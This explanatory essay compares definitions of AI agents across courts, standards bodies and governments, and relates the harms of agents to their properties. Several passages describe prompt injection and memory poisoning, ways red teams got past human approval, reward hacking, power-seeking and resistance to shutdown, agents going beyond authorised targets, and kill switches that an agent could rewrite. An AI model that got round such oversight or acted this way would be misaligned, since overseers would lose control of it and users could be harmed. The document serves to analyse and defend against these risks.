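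The judges ruled only on what "access" means in these laws and on these facts. They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users.

The case is still open. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month. On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

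When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, it said that such applications should behave like food delivery apps, which ought to operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A delivery app also acts for the customer, but it is a business with its own interests, so this comparison makes Amazon's demand sound more reasonable than comparing Muse to a personal employee would.

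### Mistakes that come from mixing the senses

Calling a system an "agent" doesn't imply that it is loyal to its user. A system can pursue goals other than its user's, and Wooldridge and Jennings listed benevolence as an optional attribute. Even in law, agents have a duty of loyalty that they sometimes break. A proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026 alleges that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of web pages after users had turned off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* stresses that no court has ruled on this. Whether or not the allegation is true, users can't rule it out by assuming that a personal agent must keep its principal's secrets. They would have to find out what data the software sends and to whom.

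The opposite mistake is to infer that responsibility has moved to the system because it acts independently. Kolt calls AI agents "actors" rather than mere tools, while the Ninth Circuit calls one a tool. The two are compatible because Kolt is describing what the systems can do, and the court was deciding who can break a particular law. Someone might excuse the company that deployed the agent if they took Kolt's description as a legal conclusion, or expect the software to do only what its user told it to if they took the court's as a technical one.

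Even when the software bears no responsibility, it can also be unclear which person or company does. The Ninth Circuit's ruling concerned whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon, and another case might involve the company that deployed the agent or the one that trained its model. A report that "the agent approved the refund" leaves out all of them. "The shop's software paid the refund, and no employee checked it" makes clear whose software it was and what it did unsupervised.

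## How do laws, standards and governments define AI agents?

US contract law defines an "electronic agent", but the term covers any ordinary web checkout. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) found no widely adopted, binding definition of AI agents in the newer sense in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Officials have mostly written working definitions for requests for comment, security advice and research papers. These definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes.

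### The United States

The most precise official description of an AI agent comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to keep agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system as one or more generative models plus a scaffold, whose tools let the model take "a range of discretionary actions".

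CAISI's definition requires a generative model, which excludes thermostats and the sell program in the flash crash. It also requires a scaffold and tools, which excludes a language model on its own. "Discretionary" presumably means that the model chooses what to do, but CAISI doesn't define the word. It is unclear, for example, whether a model has enough discretion in Anthropic's routing pattern, where it chooses between branches that the developer wrote.

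CAISI then narrowed its request to systems that can affect external state, which it explains as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". An agent that can only read files fits the general description but falls outside the request. CAISI also excluded chatbots, and systems that look up documents and add them to a model's input, if they are "not orchestrated to act autonomously", so a chatbot that a developer has set up to act autonomously is still included.

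CAISI's request for comments, which was open until 9 March 2026, is not binding. It gives "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for the systems it covers. It mentions that people can deploy these systems with little or no oversight, but doesn't make this a condition for being an agent.

In February, CAISI launched a programme to develop standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes them only as "capable of autonomous actions", with no mention of a scaffold or lasting effects. A launch announcement can be vaguer than a request that has to tell people what to write about. It also says that agents should work securely on behalf of their users, which brings in the legal sense of "agent".

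NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into security and identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary. At the launch, NIST was also collecting comments on a paper about how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. An identity standard will need a rule for what counts as one agent. CAISI's January description doesn't include such a rule, since it allows a single system to contain several sub-agents.

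### Security advice from five countries

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published advice titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It defines agentic AI systems as "composed of one or more agents" that rely on an AI model, such as a language model, to reason about the state of the world, make decisions and take actions.

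This definition is partly circular because it explains agentic systems in terms of agents. But the phrase "one or more" makes clear that a single agent is enough, a point on which other official texts disagree. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies add that these systems often combine the model with tools, external data, memory and planning, and often run without continuous human intervention. The word "often" implies that these features are typical but not required, so a system without memory could still qualify.

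The advice is not binding either. The UK agency's summary, reprinted by New Business, recommends starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. A loose definition does little harm in a document like this, because a company that follows the advice for a system that isn't an agent loses some time but probably ends up with better security.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses another mixed term, an "agentic workflow" made up of "one or more cooperating agents". Its description includes approved tools and points at which a person must approve an action. Some other definitions, however, treat the absence of human approval as a mark of agentic AI.

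### The OECD and ISO

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, separates two terms that CAISI treats as synonyms. Its working paper from February 2026, the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, identifies the features that existing definitions mention most often. A summary on the organisation's AI website, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, gives the results:

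- AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy. They use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changes.
- Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These systems break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods, with minimal human supervision.

The phrase "generally refers to" shows that the paper is reporting how other people use the words. A government doesn't have to adopt either meaning.

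The second definition has the same drawback as Sapkota and colleagues' division between single and collaborating agents. An agent that works unsupervised for eight hours on an open-ended project isn't agentic AI in this sense, because it works alone. The five countries that issued the cybersecurity advice all belong to the OECD, so their officials now have two definitions of "agentic AI" to choose from. The summary also suggests that future classifications might help governments by grading systems on autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, a list that doesn't include the number of agents.

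The working paper maps both terms to the OECD's older definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input, for some explicit or implicit objective, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent's perceptions are its input, its goals are objectives, and its actions are outputs that influence an environment. An agent is therefore one kind of AI system, and a law that covers AI systems in general needs no special clause to include it. In 2024, California's AB 2885 added nearly the same definition of AI to several state laws.

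The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an AI agent in its 2022 vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This is close to Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, with goals added. The definition is broad enough to include systems without a language model or tools. It could even cover a thermostat, if keeping a room at a set temperature counts as a goal. Like other ISO standards, ISO/IEC 22989 is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

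### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that applies to "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines these in nearly the same words as the OECD, as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The definition doesn't mention tools or planning, and an ordinary chatbot meets it.

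Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the European Commission for clarification. Lagodinsky warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

The European Commission's help page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* accepts that the term "is not legally defined" and that agents "are not a separate category of AI". But the Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover AI agents". The law firm ECIJA reported this in May in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), whose English title uses "brokers" to mean agents.

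I think the Commission is right about the scope. A tool call is an output, and the article introduces its list of outputs with "such as", so the list isn't complete. A payment or a deleted file influences a virtual environment. Lagodinsky's concern is stronger as a concern about whether the Act's duties suit agents. The Commission calls its views preliminary, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

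The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess credit. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and involving a person doesn't by itself change it. A recruitment agent that needs a manager's approval for every decision can therefore be in the same category as one that rejects applicants on its own. The provider can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that the system only does narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never if it profiles people.

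General-purpose agents are harder to classify by purpose. The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A provider also can't avoid the category by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent reads CVs, another scores them and a third draws up the shortlist, the Commission would assess all three as one system because together they serve a high-risk purpose.

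The guidelines are a non-binding draft. The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as machinery.

*AI Agents Under EU Law (2026)* argues that providers should first list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, before classifying its architecture. This fits the Commission's approach, since the same architecture can serve a high-risk purpose or a harmless one.

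**General-purpose models.** Companies that provide the general-purpose models inside most agents have separate duties, and autonomy matters more for these. According to the European Commission, a model's level of autonomy or tool use can determine whether it is designated as a model with "systemic risk". If it is, its provider must manage the risks, including those from using the model in agents.

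The closest the EU has to a rule written for agents is a disclosure requirement. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. Under the guidelines, agents should disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting".

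A provider often can't know in advance whom its agent will interact with. In that case, the Commission wants the provider to build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. This doesn't apply to exchanges between machines if nobody intends the output to reach a person.

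The duty to name the principal goes further than Article 50, which only requires that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies the duty by the need to show who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable. That reason is sensible, but a court might not find such a duty in the article. The Commission also said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (20 July 2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. They will not be legally binding even after adoption.

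### Singapore and other governments

Singapore released a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Raji and Bashir quote a passage from it that defines agentic AI as systems that "plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents". The passage also states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists common features, mainly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal.

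Singapore's framework gives searching the web as an example of an action. A search changes little or nothing outside the system, so a research assistant that only searches could count as an agent under that framework but fall outside CAISI's request, which came out the same month.

Most of the other wording is in Osmond and Jego, who collected definitions from several regulators and ministries:

- The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, describes agentic AI as combining language models with other tools so that it can "plan, reason, take actions and learn". It acknowledges that there is no formal legal definition.
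- New Zealand's business ministry describes a system that performs tasks autonomously for a user or another system, "by designing its workflow and using available tools".
- The government of New South Wales describes agents that pursue a goal "with little or no human input" and learn continuously.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents.

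All four are guidance or descriptions of the technology, and none creates a legal category. China also has a new policy on agentic AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

### The definitions side by side

The table shows what each definition requires. "Typical" means that its writers mention a feature as common without requiring it.

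| Definition | Language model? | Tools? | Planning? | External effects? | Several agents? | Low oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | No | No | No | Outputs can influence an environment | No | No |
| CAISI's request | Generative model | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they must last | No | No |
| Joint cybersecurity advice | AI model of some kind | Typical | Typical | Takes actions | No | Typical |
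| OECD, "AI agents" | No | As needed | No | Acts on its environment | No | Some autonomy |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | No | As needed | Yes | Acts on its environment | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No | No | No | Takes actions | No | No |
| Singapore, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Takes actions, such as a web search | No | Some independence |
| UK ICO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Takes actions | No | Some autonomy |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | Yes | Takes actions | No | Acts autonomously |
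| New South Wales | AI model of some kind | Yes | Yes | Takes actions | No | Yes |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, "agentic AI" | No | Yes | Yes | Acts through its tools | Yes | Yes |

Only the first of these is binding law, and it is also among the least demanding, probably deliberately. Lawmakers who want an act to last have a reason to define its subject broadly and make the duties depend on something else, such as the system's purpose. CAISI wanted useful answers about security within two months, so it had more reason to be specific.

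Every definition involves some influence on the world, but only CAISI's request requires the effects to last.

### Do the definitions confuse the model with the system?

Osmond and Jego compared eleven texts with what six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tell developers about agents. They say officials confuse the abilities of a model with the design of the system around it. They argue that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older one running in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. Rules aimed at the model would therefore not cover the permissions, sandboxes and code that determine what an agent can do.

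The criticism that AI rules fail to distinguish models from systems applies to the guiding principles of the G7 group of wealthy countries, which single out "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". It applies less to the EU's AI Act, which defines a system in Article 3(1) and a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), and the Commission distinguishes the duties attached to each. The Act is more open to criticism for allowing a model's tool use to count towards classifying it as a systemic risk, because the tools come from the software around the model, known as the scaffold. But training affects how well a model uses tools, so it is reasonable to consider the model as well.

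CAISI's description names the model and the scaffold separately, as Osmond and Jego want, but their survey doesn't assess it. Although they finished in March 2026, they examined NIST's general risk framework from 2023 and Singapore's general framework from 2020, but not the two texts on agents that appeared in January. Their eleven entries include an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Their conclusion that no framework captures agentic AI precisely enough therefore applies to an oddly chosen set of documents.

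Their objection to defining agentic AI by the number of agents is stronger, because one agent that can delete a live database is more dangerous than five that can only exchange messages. This objection applies to the definitions used by the European Data Protection Supervisor, a report on European agentic AI published by the Commission, and the OECD's working paper, but not to those used by CAISI or the joint cybersecurity advice.

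Osmond and Jego also call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that the important change is from a single response to a loop with tools, which a system either has or lacks. This is a fair point about the loop, but a coding agent that asks permission before every command and one that never asks can run in the same loop and still differ in their degree of autonomy. Their own proposed definition allows for this by requiring "minimal human intervention once objectives are set".

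Their objection to describing agents in human terms has a similar weakness. They criticise New South Wales for writing that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide", yet their own definition describes a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Such words can mislead, but it is hard to describe an agent briefly without them. They are right that a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so "learns continuously" may give the wrong impression. But an agent can still change its behaviour by saving notes and reading them later, and many engineers would call that learning.

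The ICO warned that the purposes of an agentic system might be too wide. Osmond and Jego reply that this can't happen independently of the system's programming, because the system prompt and the tools strictly limit what an agent does. The tools do set a limit, but the prompt is a weaker one, because attackers can get around it by hiding instructions in a web page. The ICO's warning also makes more sense as advice to the organisation that chooses the purpose. An organisation that followed it would give the agent a narrower job and less access to personal data, which is much what Osmond and Jego recommend.

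## Which harms come from which properties of agents?

The ICO and Osmond and Jego recommend giving an agent a narrower job and less access to personal data, which would prevent some harms but not others. A refund assistant that can see only one customer's order can still pay out too much if the shop has given it a bad target. To choose a precaution, a developer has to know which property of the agent produces the harm.

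### Goals that leave something out

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score, and it left the course and kept driving in circles because it could score well that way without finishing the race. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* calls this reward hacking. Specification gaming, a broader term, also covers systems that receive their goal in words.

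Two properties combined to produce this result. The program pursued a measurable target, and its task was underspecified in Chan and colleagues' sense, because nobody had told it how to reach the target. The score was only a proxy for what the designers wanted, and a system that can try many methods may find one that raises the score without achieving what they wanted.

Version C of the refund assistant can't do this, because its code specifies the method. It can still follow a bad rule and refund a working kettle, but anyone who reads the code can predict that mistake. If the shop trained version D to close as many complaints as possible, the model might learn to refund everyone, or to write replies so discouraging that customers give up.

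More capable systems can be more prone to reward hacking. Chan and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models or longer training could abruptly increase it, because a better optimiser finds loopholes that a weaker one misses. A developer who sees no reward hacking in a small model therefore can't assume that a larger one will be free of it.

### Actions that nobody checks

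When an agent acts directly, there is no person in between who might catch an error. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of people catching one, which they date to 1980. Computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and discovered that the alarm was false.

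The check worked because those people had a second source of information. Someone who approves an agent's actions often sees only the agent's own description of what it is about to do.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) suggests that this kind of approval is weak. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their flaws, spent a year testing deployed agents. Getting past human approval was the failure it exploited most consistently. Reviewers tired of repeated requests, some agents didn't always ask for approval, and some harmful results came from a series of steps that each looked too minor to need review.

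Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to determine when an agent must ask for approval, basing the summary shown to the reviewer on the actual tool calls, and making approval stricter for actions that are hard to reverse. Its announcement gives no counts, and a red team is trying to make approval fail, so we can't infer from the finding how often approval fails in ordinary use.

Even an attentive reviewer would miss some harms because no single action causes them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A landlord who approved each increase individually might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

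### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Indirect prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions, is most damaging when the agent has something worth stealing. In 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

A language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's text in the same input and can't reliably distinguish the two, so instructions in the stranger's text can lead it to fetch private data and send it out. This attack requires an agent that reads strangers' text, has access to private data and can send data out. Removing any one of these three properties prevents it.

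*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of hidden prompts that made an AI assistant leak data silently. Security researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it shows that such an attack can work but doesn't show how often criminals succeed with one.

Later in 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule called the "Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be subject to a person's approval or some other reliable check.

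Version D has all three properties. It reads customers' messages, looks up accounts, and both pays refunds and writes replies. Removing one property would prevent data theft but not every kind of harm. For example, if the shop restricted the account lookup to the logged-in customer, an attacker couldn't steal anyone else's data. But a customer could still persuade the model to pay too large a refund, because that requires only untrusted text and a payment tool.

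A rule that applies to one session at a time can also fail if the agent has long-term memory. Microsoft's red team found that a single successful injection could plant instructions in an agent's memory and affect later sessions. An agent could read a malicious page in a session with no private data, then follow the page's instructions in a later session that has private data. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep treating anything the agent saved from an untrusted page as untrusted.

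### Reasons to keep resources and options

Suppose an agent could spend an hour getting access to a supplier's database, which would save it five minutes on every later task. This would waste time if the agent had only one task to do, but save time overall if it had more than twelve, almost whatever the tasks were. Chan and colleagues call something a "convergent instrumental goal" if, like money, it is useful for pursuing a wide range of goals.

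The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases an argument about catastrophic risk on this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that are highly capable, make plans using a model of the world, and accurately represent what they could do with more power. If such a system has objectives that its designers didn't intend, it may have reason to gather resources and resist correction, since it is less likely to achieve them if someone switches it off.

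One objection is that this shows only that power would be useful to the system, not that the system would seek it. Gathering resources takes time and may attract attention, so an agent with a narrow task and a deadline may have nothing to gain from it. Developers can also train against such behaviour. But companies have commercial reasons to give agents longer and broader jobs, so fewer agents may be limited to narrow tasks over time.

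Chan and colleagues offer tentative evidence. They cite Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. They point out that a model may express such a goal without ever acting on it. The agents in the 2025 experiments on goal drift also had some trouble keeping to the goals they were given, which would probably make it harder for them to carry out a long-term plan.

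### Groups of agents

Agents that are safe separately can cause harm together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together.
- In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others.
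- In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when the simulated sellers learned to charge high prices.

An experiment on miscoordination used pairs of GPT-3.5 models as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Pairs of ordinary models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When the researchers trained one model on the US convention of moving right and the other on the Indian convention of moving left, the pair failed in 31 of 40. Either convention works if everyone follows it, and both setups had two drivers, so the additional failures came from the incompatible training and not the number of agents.

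Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that clash with what other people want. Making every agent faithful to its user wouldn't prevent conflict if the users have opposing interests.

Hammond and colleagues also discuss the 2010 flash crash, in which the mutual fund's sell program sped up as other firms traded more. They list it under two of their risk factors. One is destabilising dynamics, in which systems that adapt to one another create feedback loops. The other is network effects, in which a minor change to some agents or their connections can greatly change how the whole group behaves.

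The crash suggests that programs can do harm together even when nobody designed them to cooperate. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from their interaction, because such a large sale might have lowered prices anyway. The programs also weren't built on language models, so the crash is only indirect evidence about today's agents.

### How the lists of risks compare

Several organisations have published lists of what can go wrong with agents. What each contains depends partly on how its compilers worked.

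In early 2023, before most current agents existed, Chan and colleagues tried to anticipate harms from earlier research. Their list includes slow social harms that are unlikely to appear in an incident report. For example, governments and companies might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time until people had lost much of their collective control, or power might concentrate among the few who run the systems.

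Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes a list of ways AI agents fail, based on the company's red teaming, a review by its research and security teams, and interviews with outside developers. The list separates security failures from safety failures, such as giving some users worse service than others. It also separates failures new to agents from those already seen in other AI systems.

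The 2026 update adds seven categories. In one, an attacker alters the description of a third-party tool, which changes an agent's behaviour without any malicious code. In another, one agent claims permissions it doesn't have and a second agent accepts the claim. Microsoft reports that a year of testing confirmed some of its earlier predictions and disproved others, but doesn't say which.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, released its list of ten risks in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 researchers, companies and other users contributed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link most of the entries to a named incident or attack. The last entry, "rogue agents", covers misalignment and concealment. Much of the list overlaps with Microsoft's, but the two are not independent, because Microsoft says that two members of its red team sat on OWASP's expert review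 board.

In NIST's January 2026 request for information, CAISI sorts security risks into three classes by their source. The first is attacks through data, including prompt injection. The second is backdoors deliberately placed in a model. The third is models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, for instance by gaming a specification. CAISI asked for comments on these risks but not on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so its three classes don't cover attacks by criminals whose agents work as intended.

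The University of California, Berkeley published a risk-management profile for agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile extends NIST's general AI risk framework and covers agents that copy themselves or undermine oversight. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but objects that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". For example, an off switch would do little to stop an agent that can rewrite the rules for using it.

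The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, covers general-purpose AI as a whole. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

| List | Main basis | Harms it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Reasoning from earlier research | Delayed social harm, loss of collective control |
| Microsoft | Red teaming, internal review and interviews | Failures of approval, poisoned memory, attacks on agents that use a screen |
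| OWASP | Expert contributions and named incidents | Hijacked goals, misused tools, stolen privileges |
| CAISI | Officials' classification for a request for comments | Attacks through data, backdoors, misaligned models |
| Berkeley | Extension of NIST's general framework | Self-replication, undermined oversight |
| Hammond and colleagues | Earlier research, real cases and new experiments | Miscoordination, conflict, collusion |
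| International AI Safety Report | Expert review of research | Malicious use and systemic risks, as well as malfunctions |

### Autonomy, access and stakes

Mitchell and colleagues claim that risks to people increase as people hand over more control to an agent. They base this on statements about agents collected from research, surveys and product marketing, and on their analysis of how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They did not test the claim by varying an agent's autonomy and measuring the result.

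Several of their examples concern what an agent can access as much as how autonomous it is. An agent could drain a bank account only if it were connected to the account, however autonomous it was. They also say that developers can secure less autonomous systems by controlling what code the agent can reach, for example by blocking communication with third parties. Chan and colleagues note that many factory robots are highly autonomous but affect only the product they are making.

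A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

```
expected loss = number of actions × chance of an error
                × chance that nobody stops it × cost of the error
```

Suppose that version D handles 1,000 refunds a month and gets 2% of them wrong, and that an employee who reviews each payment would catch 80% of the mistakes. The table gives the expected monthly loss.

| Average cost of an error | With review | Without review |
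|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has no payment tool | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | $200 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Autonomy matters, since removing the review multiplies the loss by five, but how much it adds to the risk depends on access and stakes. Removing the review costs the shop $800 a month in the second row and $8,000 in the third. A reviewed assistant with expensive errors also loses the shop twice as much as an unreviewed one with cheap errors.

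The formula also simplifies the effect of review. If the employee has so many requests to review that she catches only 20% of the mistakes, the loss from $50 errors rises from $200 to $800, although the assistant's official level of autonomy hasn't changed. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval may also take more actions, which gives it more chances to make mistakes.

These effects are hard to separate by comparing products already on the market. A company may give its most trusted agent both more freedom and more access, which would make autonomy look more dangerous than it is. Or it may supervise agents more closely where mistakes would be more serious, which would make autonomy look safer than it is. When Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls, Claude gave some of the highest autonomy scores to routine monitoring that carried very little risk.

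Some experiments vary one property at a time. The driving test varied the convention each model had learned, Pan and colleagues varied model size and training time, and Perez and colleagues varied the amount of reinforcement learning. These experiments show that training and capability can affect behaviour, but they don't separate the effects of autonomy from those of access.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues called for measures of agency that would help researchers learn when agency causes harm and when it is only correlated with harm. In January 2026, CAISI was still asking how security risks vary with a model's capability, its tools and the way people deploy it. A shop could study a small part of this question with simulated customers by giving version D the same thousand complaints with and without requiring an employee's approval, then repeating both runs with a higher payment limit.

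## How does the definition change safety claims and the reach of rules?

Suppose the online shop announces that all its AI agents have passed a security review. The number of systems this covers depends on what the shop means by "agent". The table applies five definitions to four versions of the refund assistant. Version A only answers questions, B can also look up an order, C pays refunds through a fixed pipeline, and D investigates complaints and decides what to pay.

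| Version | Russell and Norvig | Anthropic | CAISI | OECD, "AI agents" | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Probably not | No |
| B | Yes | No | No, it changes nothing outside itself | Arguably | No |
| C | Yes | No, a workflow | Probably not | Arguably | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The announcement could therefore cover all four systems or none. The OECD column is the hardest to fill in because *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* lists acting, using tools and adapting as features of an agent but doesn't specify how much of each an agent needs. Version B uses a tool but hardly acts on anything, and version C acts by making payments to customers but hardly adapts.

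Version D fails only the Index's rules. Staufer and colleagues wrote those rules to select widely available general-purpose products, so a system's absence from the Index is not evidence that it is safe.

### The pipeline that escapes

CAISI's description of an agent, in NIST's request for information, requires discretion, but the model in version C only chooses a label. A rule that used this description would probably leave out version C, even though it pays refunds that nobody checks. The rule would probably cover version D even if it could never pay more than $5.

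Version C could arguably be left out, since its mistakes are predictable and ordinary software testing may be enough. But its lack of discretion doesn't limit the damage it could do. The sell program in the 2010 flash crash also followed a fixed rule.

Any boundary also gives developers a reason to redesign their systems to fall outside it. If a rule applied to models that have a tool for changing external state, the developer of version D could remove the payment tool, have the model end its answer with "refund: $12", and have ordinary code read that line and pay. The model would then have only read tools, but its output would still determine who gets money and how much. CAISI's wording avoids this loophole because it depends on what the whole system can affect.

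Some redesigns are worth encouraging, such as having the code check the amount before it pays.

Osmond and Jego warn that reserving "agentic AI" for the top two levels of an autonomy scale would create a "safe harbour" for agents one level below, which already have tools and a loop. Most official definitions don't use numbered levels, but a definition that requires several agents has a similar effect. Under the OECD's definition, for example, a company could merge three cooperating agents into one and no longer have "agentic AI".

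In marketing, vendors have the opposite incentive, to call their software an agent. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner used "agent washing" to describe vendors rebranding chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents without adding much agency. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were genuine, a figure that depends on Gartner's own standard. The shop's supplier could call version C an agent in a brochure and a workflow on a compliance form, and the shop couldn't learn from either word whether the software can pay people without approval.

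### What a safety claim is about

Even with an agreed definition, "the agent is safe" can refer to several things:

- **The model.** METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.
- **The model with its scaffold.**
- **A configured product**, with the permissions and safeguards that a customer gets.
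- **A group of instances**, meaning many copies that run at once and may communicate.

Evidence about one of these may not hold for another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's sentence gives the condition only for Sol, so the test may compare two models or, if Astra ran with safeguards, a bare model with a protected product.

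The number of runs matters too. A model that oversteps in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without overstepping (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Safety claims are even harder to make about groups of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 decisions would have a 98% chance of including none that the monitor would block, even though it blocked about 21,000 that month. Agents can also act together. Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page.

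### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. The score compares the number of actions a model uses with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

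| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
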